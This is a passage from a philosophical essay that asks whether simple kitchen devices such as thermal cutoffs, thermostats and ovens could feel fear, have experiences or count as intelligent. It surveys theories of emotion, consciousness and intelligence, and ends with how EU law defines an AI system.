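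The page presents this as a warning against overinterpretation, and the last three words do suggest that he wasn't entirely serious. Still, Vehicle 2a does better than the cutoff. Its response is scalable, since a brighter light makes it move faster, and it clearly avoids the source. Crossing the wires even gives a fair imitation of Darwin's opposites, although no single cart has both kinds of behaviour. But 2a stops as soon as the lamp is switched off, with no sign that it was ever agitated. Its "fear" also affects only its wheels, because it has nothing else to affect. If the fly were wired like this, it would walk back to its food as soon as the paddle had passed.

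The cart is a useful example because we know everything about it. Someone watching it from outside might well think it has a temperament, but would find two wires if they opened it up.

### Emotions as error signals

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of essays from a pseudonymous science blog, takes the thermostat much more seriously as a model of emotion. It calls the gap between the temperature a thermostat senses and its set point an error signal, and argues that thirst is one too. The brain compares the concentration of the blood with a reference range, and drinking removes the difference. We can tell that thirst is the error rather than the measurement because drinking enough brings thirst to zero, while the concentration only returns to its normal range.

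Fear fits the same pattern. A complicated process estimates how much danger is nearby, perhaps from whether anything looks or sounds like a tiger, and the brain compares this with an acceptable level. The error is roughly

fear = danger estimate − acceptable danger,

whenever the result is above zero. Running away brings it down. In general, "An emotion is the error signal in a behavioral biological control system."

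The word "biological" excludes the thermostat, and Slime Mold Time Mold elsewhere restricts emotions to conscious error signals. Both restrictions need an argument. Without them, a thermostat in a cold house would have an emotion, but it would be feeling cold, not fear. Only a device that estimated danger could have fear. The cutoff doesn't qualify, even if 155 °C is treated as its acceptable level, because it never produces a signal for how far the temperature is from that level. A sheet at 156 °C has the same effect on the contacts as one at 300 °C.

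An error signal does have two of the marks. It is scalable, and it is in some sense negative, because the system works to get rid of it. But it doesn't obviously persist. A thermostat's error disappears once the house is warm, whereas a fly stays agitated after the shadow has gone, so the danger estimate would have to fade slowly. Generalisation is harder still to explain. The blog gives thirst, cold and hunger separate control systems, and nothing in the basic picture explains why an error in one should change how an animal responds to something unrelated. The definition also counts needing to pee as an emotion, which is far from ordinary usage.

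### The thermostat that hears a weather forecast

The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen has considered what a thermostat would need to suffer from something that hasn't happened yet. An ordinary thermostat can at most fail to reach its set point now. Hyvärinen imagines one that can make predictions and has a weather forecast implying that it will soon be unable to keep the house warm.

Suppose it earns one point for every hour in which the house stays near the set point, and predicts that it will earn 24 points over the next day. The forecast of a hard frost cuts this prediction to 15, a drop of 9 points, though the house is still warm. In reinforcement learning, such a drop is an error like the one that corrected the oven guard's estimates, and Hyvärinen suggests that it could count as frustration.

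He adds several other routes to the same result:

- The thermostat might get a penalty from an internal signal whenever it finds that it can't control the temperature.
- A part that evaluates its performance might conclude that it is failing at its main task.
- Its owner might throw it away if it fails. A programmer could add a penalty for situations that make this likely, or a vastly more intelligent thermostat might work out the danger for itself.
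- It might simulate the cold night in advance, and the failure in the simulation might set off the same reaction as a real one.

This thermostat could have all four marks. A worse forecast means a bigger drop, the drop is negative, it lasts as long as the forecast stands, and it could affect anything the thermostat decides in the meantime. The third route adds a danger to the device itself, which the guard's alarm lacked. Still, Hyvärinen says he can't conclusively answer whether such mechanisms amount to what we usually call fear. He calls part of the example contrived, and it is much more complex than a bimetal strip. The device that might be afraid has predictions, rewards, an assessment of itself and perhaps a future to lose, all of which the one-shot cutoff lacks.

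### Is there something it is like to be a thermostat?

All of this concerns fear as a state with a job. The philosopher David Chalmers asked about experience, in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, and was willing to consider that a thermostat might have some. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The structure of our experience matches the structure of the information in our brains. The colours we see vary along three dimensions, for example, and so do the brain states that distinguish them.
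2. This match may reflect a basic law of nature, that information has an experiential side as well as a physical one.
3. As we go from people to mice to slugs, the processing of information becomes simpler, and experience presumably does too. There is no obvious point at which it would vanish.
4. A thermostat has three information states, which lead to heating, to cooling and to no action. It may therefore have three very simple experiences.

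He compared these to seeing nothing but black, white or grey, then added that even this comparison credited the thermostat with too much, because we see black and white as part of a rich visual world. He offered the law in step 2 as speculation and didn't claim that a thermostat can think. But he thought that anyone who finds the idea crazy should name something that experience obviously requires and a thermostat lacks.

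Some theories hold that a state is conscious only if information about it is available throughout the brain, and others that it is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in it. A thermostat meets neither condition. These conditions may not be *obviously* required, so they don't quite answer Chalmers, but they do show that he needs step 2 and can't rely on step 3 alone, because a gradual decline can still end at zero.

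Step 2 also makes experience extremely common. A bimetal disc has two positions, the circuit it controls is live or dead, and a stone on the windowsill is warm or cool. If information is enough, each of these might have an experience. Chalmers was willing to say that a rock may contain simple conscious systems without being conscious itself. Searle thought it obvious that thermostats have no beliefs, and he found it no more believable that they have experiences.

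### One bit

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts by comparing a person with a photodiode, a component that responds to light. When a photodiode distinguishes light from dark, it rules out one alternative, which is one bit of information. A person who sees a bright screen rules out an immense number of alternatives, including every other picture that could have been on it.

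The amount of information isn't enough. A camera chip with a million such photodiodes can be in 2^1,000,000 states, so it carries a million bits. But if you cut the chip into a million pieces, one for each photodiode, each would respond exactly as before, so the whole chip adds nothing to its parts. Tononi's Φ (phi) measures how much a system's parts constrain one another beyond what they do separately. The chip's Φ is zero, whereas in 2008 Tononi accepted that a single photodiode might have exactly one bit of consciousness.

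Under a stricter 2014 version of the theory, a photodiode has a minimal experience only if its detector is joined to a second element that feeds back to it. A system in which causes run only one way has no experience. The photodiode's experience would be something like "this rather than not this". It wouldn't be of light or dark, since the device has nothing to compare with light except its absence.

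That counts against the cutoff, because in a one-shot device the pellet moves the contacts, but the contacts affect the pellet only through the oven. A thermostat belongs to a loop that runs through the heater and the air, so the whole heating system might score a little above zero, though the score would depend on how one divided the system into parts. The oven that judges doneness has no advantage. If engineers built its camera model as a circuit with signals travelling only from input to output, the circuit would score zero, lower than the photodiode, no matter how well the oven baked.

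Critics think such results discredit the theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that large, regular networks of simple logic gates, which do nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that a big enough grid of gates would be conscious. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Other researchers, including some who reject the theory, thought the letter went too far. The theory at least gives a definite reason for treating the photodiode and the pellet differently, but nobody can independently check whether it is right about either.

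### From one bit to an interest

Suppose Chalmers is right, and a cutoff has one simple experience while its contacts are closed and another once they are open. It still wouldn't be afraid. Fear is unpleasant, and if the two states are defined only by their difference from each other, nothing makes either of them bad. We could swap the two experiences without changing anything else in the device. Fear is also about something that may happen. A pellet cutoff with closed contacts is in the same information state in a cold kitchen and at 150 °C, so its experience couldn't change as the danger approached. The second experience would begin only when the heater stopped, and would presumably continue after the cutoff was replaced.

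For the same reason, it isn't clear that such an experience would give the cutoff any moral claim on us. On a common view, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, a creature's interests count because it can suffer or enjoy things. That requires some experiences that feel good or bad, so having experiences isn't enough by itself.

Behaviour can provide evidence of this, though never proof. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported that hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were more likely to leave a kind of shell they liked less. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell. The hungry flies that left their food may have been doing something similar. The oven guard could also weigh overheating against a ruined dinner if its designers gave each a number. A trade-off is therefore better evidence in an animal, because nobody designed its nervous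 system to produce one.

Two other views would extend moral status to more beings. In his 2022 book *Reality+*, Chalmers imagined conscious beings who think and pursue projects but never feel pleasure or pain, and argued that it would be wrong to kill them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that a machine with preferences and plans could matter morally even if it felt nothing. Neither view gives much reason to think the cutoff matters morally, because it has no projects. The forecasting thermostat or a reward-trained guard would come a little closer to qualifying, but only if their predictions and rewards amount to caring how things turn out.

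Kitchens contain so many cutoffs that a cautious person might still worry about even a tiny chance that each can suffer. But to act on that worry, we would need to know what makes a cutoff suffer. It might be the heat, the melting, or the years of being held shut against a spring. Nothing about the device makes it more likely to suffer from any of these than from their absence, so we couldn't tell whether preventing them would help or harm it.

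## Where does the line to intelligence lie?

A device could be intelligent without feeling anything, so we can't judge how intelligent a cutoff is from doubts about whether it can suffer. We also have no agreed definition of intelligence to measure it against. Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that when Sternberg and Detterman asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define intelligence in 1986, their answers all differed somewhat. Definitions of machine intelligence differ too. Some are based on how a machine chooses what to do, some on how often it succeeds, and some on how quickly it learns.

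### The thermostat on the bottom rung

In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort agents by how they choose. They use "agent" very loosely, for more or less anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, summarise their five kinds:

- A *simple reflex agent* responds to what it senses now, by a fixed rule. The thermostat is a standard example.
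- A *model-based reflex agent* also keeps a simple internal model. A robot vacuum cleaner might remember where it has already been.
- A *goal-based agent* uses its model to work out whether a possible action would achieve an aim, like a robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that arrives on time.
- A *utility-based agent* scores the possible outcomes and picks the best trade-off, for instance between time, cost and comfort.
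- A *learning agent* improves with experience.

The cutoff and the food probe belong with the thermostat. An oven that estimates a roast's thickness from past readings keeps track of something it can't sense directly, which puts it on the second rung. To reach the third, it would have to compare actions before choosing one, for example by predicting how the roast would turn out at 150 °C and at 180 °C.

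Learning doesn't really belong at the top of this ladder. In the textbook, a learning agent is one of the other kinds with an extra part that adjusts it based on results, so a thermostat could learn and still choose by reflex. The ladder also doesn't show where intelligence begins. Adlam and colleagues reserve "agency" for something close to the utility-based kind, which models the world, evaluates alternative actions and can reliably take the best one. They accept that other fields may need looser definitions.

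### Success across all possible environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what ten well-known definitions of human intelligence had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

1. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action.
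2. The agent's success in environment μ, written V(μ), is the total reward it can expect there. No environment pays out more than 1 in total.
3. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
4. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

The agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

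Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ).

Suppose it takes 40 bits to describe an environment that rewards an agent for keeping an oven near 180 °C. That environment's weight is then 2^(−40), so even perfect control adds only about a trillionth to the thermostat's score. In other environments, the thermostat succeeds only if its one rule happens to be right or it gets rewarded whatever it does. Its score is therefore close to the bottom of the scale. Legg and Hutter also place Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, near the bottom because it could only play chess. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best.

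If chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, these weights make the thermostat's success count about 10^289 times as much as Deep Blue's, so the thermostat might well get the higher score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring performance across many environments but rejects justifying the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small, but 20 extra bits would cut the weight of a 40-bit environment by a factor of about a million. No program can calculate K exactly, so Υ defines intelligence without providing a practical test for it.

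### Skill that the designers paid for

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, so we can infer general intelligence from their skill. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence, so we can't make the same inference about the program. Grace made a similar point about the toaster.

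He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

*Priors* are the part of the solution that the system has from the start, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution missing from both the starting system and the simplest answer to the training examples.

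Suppose two ovens learn to judge bread equally well, with a skill of 0.9. Each starts with a tenth of the solution, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first needs experience worth 0.4, so its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9. The second needs experience worth 0.9, so its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.45, although its skill is the same.

A cutoff has its whole solution from the start, so its priors are 1 and its generalisation difficulty is 0. Its score is therefore 0, however reliably it opens. The same is true of an ordinary thermostat and a food probe.

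Whether a trained oven is intelligent depends on what we count as the system. Chollet says that when a training procedure produces a network for playing a game, the procedure is the intelligent system. He calls the finished network a "skill program", a fixed version of what the procedure has learned. By the same reasoning, the model that interprets an oven's camera images would be a skill program, and the intelligent system would be the training procedure, which remains with the manufacturer.

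Chollet claims only that this definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet also proposed a set of visual puzzles, called ARC, as a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

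### One thermostat that learns and one Go player that doesn't

Many people would say the important difference is whether a device adapts to the results it gets. Some older definitions of intelligence include this idea. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist W. F. Dearborn, who defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience".

Suppose the cook wants the example oven to reach 180 °C by six o'clock. From cold, this takes 15.3 minutes. A self-tuning thermostat starts with an estimate of 10 minutes, so the oven is late. The thermostat then moves its estimate halfway towards the actual heating time. Its next three estimates are 12.7, 14.0 and 14.7 minutes. If the door seal then wears, so that the oven loses 9 watts per degree instead of 6, heating takes 18.3 minutes, and the estimates gradually rise to match.

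This thermostat learns from experience, yet few people would call it intelligent. It can learn only one number, and its designers decided which one and how to correct it. Chollet's formula explains this judgment well, because the designers built in almost the whole solution. So adaptation isn't enough for intelligence, and how much a device can learn must matter too.

It is harder to say whether adaptation is necessary. The network in AlphaGo that takes in a Go position and returns a move doesn't change during play. DeepMind reported in 2016 that this network, without looking ahead, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that simulated 100,000 continuations for each move. If a person played that well at a glance, we would surely call their play intelligent, even after learning that they had stopped improving.

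After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, but he still scored above average on an intelligence test. His case shows only that intelligence doesn't require *lasting* changes, because he could work on an unfamiliar problem while it was in front of him.

A fixed program also can't learn from its losses, a weakness that Pachi didn't expose. In 2023, researchers reported a way to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, by luring it into a mistake about large encircled groups of stones. One strong amateur learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games. A human champion would probably have become suspicious after a few losses, but KataGo's network didn't change between games.

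Legg and Hutter discuss a similar puzzle about children, who know less than adults but learn quickly. They think the answer depends on how long someone has to solve a problem. A person who solves it at once may only be drawing on experience, while a person with enough time may solve it just by trying every possibility. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, more explicitly separates having knowledge from being able to learn. He writes that a trained system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at acquiring new knowledge but "not zero intelligence", because it can still use what it has. That seems a fairer description of the Go network than calling it as unintelligent as a fuse or ignoring that it can't learn.

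### A table with an answer for everything

If a device can be intelligent without learning, perhaps good behaviour in enough different situations is all it needs. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that this can't be right. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible typed conversation for an hour:

1. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side makes sense.
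2. A judge types a remark. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark, and types the reply given there.
3. The judge types something else. The machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and continues in the same way until the hour is over.

Block held that a machine that looks up its replies in a table has the intelligence of a toaster, even if a judge might think it a clever conversation partner. He said that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its behaviour, and this counts against Legg and Hutter's definition, which places no limits on an agent's internal workings. They treat an agent as a rule that gives an action for every possible history. A big enough table could contain any such rule for as long as a test lasts, including a fast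 learner's.

One could imagine a table for an oven too. Suppose the oven has three sensors, each with 100 possible readings, and checks them every 30 seconds for an hour. The table would need the right command for each of (100^3)^120 = 10^720 possible histories of readings, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Block's machine is just as impossible to build, but he was arguing about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample is enough for that. The impossibility matters much more when we judge real machines. Adlam and colleagues argue that no table could work in a complex setting, so a successful system has to encode how different features affect the outcome, for example that rain makes walking less attractive. So if a real machine behaves well in a very wide range of situations, we have good reason to think it isn't just looking up answers.

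Djordjevic uses a small calculation to illustrate the difference. An agent sees two bits of information, only one of which determines the right action. In a kitchen, these might be whether the centre of a pie is cooked and whether the dish is blue. One agent learns to use just the bit that matters, and another memorises the right action for all four combinations. Both are perfect on the cases they trained on. When the number of irrelevant details varied across 1,000 simulated environments, the first agent succeeded every time and the second only 54 per cent of the time. Djordjevic built the example to make this point, so it doesn't show how often real systems fail this way.

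A thermostat's lookup table would have about two lines, one for too hot and one for too cold. Following the rule is almost the same as looking up the answer, so a skeptic can say of a real thermostat what Block said of his imaginary machine. The Go network can't be a list of answers, because there are about 10^170 legal positions and the network has only a few million numbers. It has to treat many positions alike because of something they have in common.

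Such a system seems to need a predictive model of its environment. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate one. Their method recovers the model from the agent's choices, roughly as follows. Suppose a vent opens on 70 per cent of attempts, and an oven guard may choose between two goals, that the vent opens at least k times in ten attempts or that it opens fewer than k times. A capable guard chooses "at least" when k is 7, because the chance of that is 65 per cent. When k is 8, the chance is only 38 per cent, so it switches to "fewer". An observer can infer from the switch that the guard's choices reflect a probability of about 0.7. With 100 attempts, the estimate would be more precise.

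The theorem has little bearing on kitchen devices. A thermostat doesn't meet its conditions because it can't accept a new goal, let alone one with several steps. The theorem also doesn't rule out Block's machine. If someone made a table of the guard's best choices for every goal, an observer could extract the same 0.7 from the table. "Contains a model" therefore has a rather weak meaning here. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. The theorem does give us a reason to expect predictive knowledge in any system that can pursue many different goals, however its makers trained it.

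### Five requirements, and the verdicts so far

A recent checklist considers a device's organisation instead of giving it a score. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires an agent to have all of the following, at least in part:

- a *standing intent*, or lasting commitment;
- *perception* of its situation;
- an *appraisal* of how much that situation matters;
- *selection* of behaviour within limits;
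- *feedback* that it can use to revise what it does.

The thermostat fails on appraisal, which requires interpreting the current reading in light of other stored information, such as a memory or a prediction, and weighing how much the situation matters. Comparing the temperature with a set point does neither. The thermostat gets partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching, but no outcome changes how it behaves next time. Ferreira calls it a "delegated system", one that carries out a task for somebody without being organised as an agent, and gives scheduled automation rules and simple chatbots the same label.

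The checklist is a theoretical proposal about agency, without experimental results, and Ferreira thinks a system can be intelligent without being an agent. But the checklist does show why adding one ability may not be enough for agency, because the self-tuning thermostat can revise its guesses but doesn't appraise anything.

The table applies these proposals to the four devices. Its verdicts are inferences from the definitions, except for the thermostat's place on the ladder and on Ferreira's checklist.

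| Proposal | Safety cutoff | Thermostat | Food probe | Doneness-judging oven with a fixed, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig's ladder | Simple reflex | Simple reflex | Simple reflex | Model-based reflex, if it tracks something it can't sense |
| Legg and Hutter: success in all environments | Near the bottom | Near the bottom | Near the bottom | Still near the bottom, because it can only cook |
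| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skill | Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero for the installed model, more for the process that trained it |
| Block: how the machine produces its behaviour | No sign of intelligence | No sign of intelligence | No sign of intelligence | Undecided. It isn't a table of answers, but that may not be enough. |
| Ferreira: five requirements for an agent | Not an agent | Delegated system, not an agent | Delegated system, not an agent | Probably a delegated system. It interprets its readings but doesn't weigh how much they matter. |

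The proposals define intelligence differently, but under all of them the cutoff has at most a trace of it. They also separate the doneness-judging oven from the simpler devices less than one might expect. That oven does best on the ladder, which is based on how a device reaches a decision, and worst on Chollet's measure, which is based on what it can still learn. Someone who says that this oven is "nearer to intelligence" than the cutoff is probably thinking of how it reaches a decision.

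### Falling off the bottom of the scale

Most of these proposals treat intelligence as a matter of degree. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which adopts Chollet's definition, describes general intelligence as a scale of generality rather than something a system either has or lacks. Dennett likewise saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a person.

In a 2022 paper, the biologist Michael Levin also took a gradual view, arranging systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. With a clock, you have to alter its parts. With a thermostat, you can change the set point without knowing how it works inside. You can train many animals with rewards, and you can give a person reasons. On this scale the cutoff belongs with the clock. The thermostat, the food probe and the camera-guided oven are one step up, because the cook only has to choose a temperature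 or a picture. The reward-trained guard is higher still, at least while it can learn.

Levin's scale is useful for deciding which method to try first, but it can also stretch words like "agent" far beyond their ordinary meaning. Adlam and colleagues describe his argument that even a traumatic memory can count as an agent, because it keeps itself going when the person tries to suppress it. They think this may be illuminating in biology but is far removed from the deliberation that interests them.

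Other philosophers think a system must pass a threshold before it has beliefs or desires. For Dretske that threshold is learning, which is awkward because the self-tuning thermostat may pass it while a newly hatched cuckoo doesn't. Bennett's view is easier to combine with a gradual one. He agreed that wanting comes in degrees but said that some things can still fall too low to want anything at all.

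Many things that come in degrees can also be absent entirely. People can be more or less rich, and some have no money at all, whereas every stone and teaspoon has some mass. The gradual view rules out sharp steps between levels of intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether everything has at least some. Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero on Legg and Hutter's scale, because it gets some reward somewhere, but a device with everything built in scores exactly zero on Chollet's.

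We don't need to know exactly where intelligence begins to say that a safety cutoff lacks it, because the lack of a sharp boundary makes only borderline cases unclear. When a cake bakes for 40 minutes, no single second turns it from undone to done, and for several minutes near the end, two good bakers might reasonably disagree about whether it is done. But both would be right to say that the batter isn't done when it goes into the oven.

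A one-shot cutoff is not close to the line to intelligence. It has one input and one movement, keeps no record, compares no alternatives, and can't use the result of what it did. A thermostat has slightly more, but disagreement about it doesn't make it a borderline case. People often disagree because one means control and another means learning or understanding, and a more precise boundary on one scale wouldn't settle which scale to use.

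### Where European law draws its line

Lawmakers need a clear boundary because companies need to know which rules apply to them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and *infers*, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Under this definition, such a system "may" adapt after people start using it. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

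The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition treat adaptation as optional, because of the word "may", and the ability to infer as essential. They exclude some simple programs, such as those that predict by averaging past values or rely on traditional rules of thumb. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

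The cutoff is clearly outside the definition, because engineers chose its trip temperature and what happens at that temperature. An ordinary thermostat, a food probe, and an electronic cutoff that compares a reading with a stored number are outside for the same reason. The camera-guided oven is very probably inside, because it uses a model trained on data to judge the food and then acts on the result. It doesn't matter that the model never changes after installation.

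The legal test therefore gives almost the opposite result to a test based on adaptation. The self-tuning thermostat changes with experience, but it is probably not an AI system under the Act, because people wrote the rule it uses to correct its guess and that rule is close to the simple averaging that the guidelines exclude. The camera model is an AI system even though it doesn't change. The guidelines also list a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by rules of thumb as an example of what the definition excludes, though such a program could beat a grandmaster. The Act is meant to cover systems whose behaviour may be hard to foresee or explain, and these aren't necessarily the most capable ones.

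Amendments to the Act came into force in July 2026. The National Law Review reported that they postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Neither change affects whether an oven's program counts as an AI system.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, draws a different line. It requires an independent body to assess certain products before they go on sale, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". To be in this category, a product must perform a safety function and its behaviour must evolve through machine learning. The regulation excludes household appliances that EU rules on electrical safety or radio equipment already cover, so it wouldn't normally apply to a home oven, but it could apply to a machine in an industrial bakery.

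Suppose such a machine has both a thermal cutoff and a camera system that uses machine learning to judge when the bread is done. Neither belongs in the category. The cutoff performs a safety function, but its behaviour doesn't evolve. The camera system only decides when to stop baking, and the cutoff still protects the machine if the camera system gets this wrong. If the manufacturer replaced the cutoff with a guard that kept learning when to cut the power, the guard would belong in the category, because an inspector could no longer assume that it would respond next year as it did in the test.
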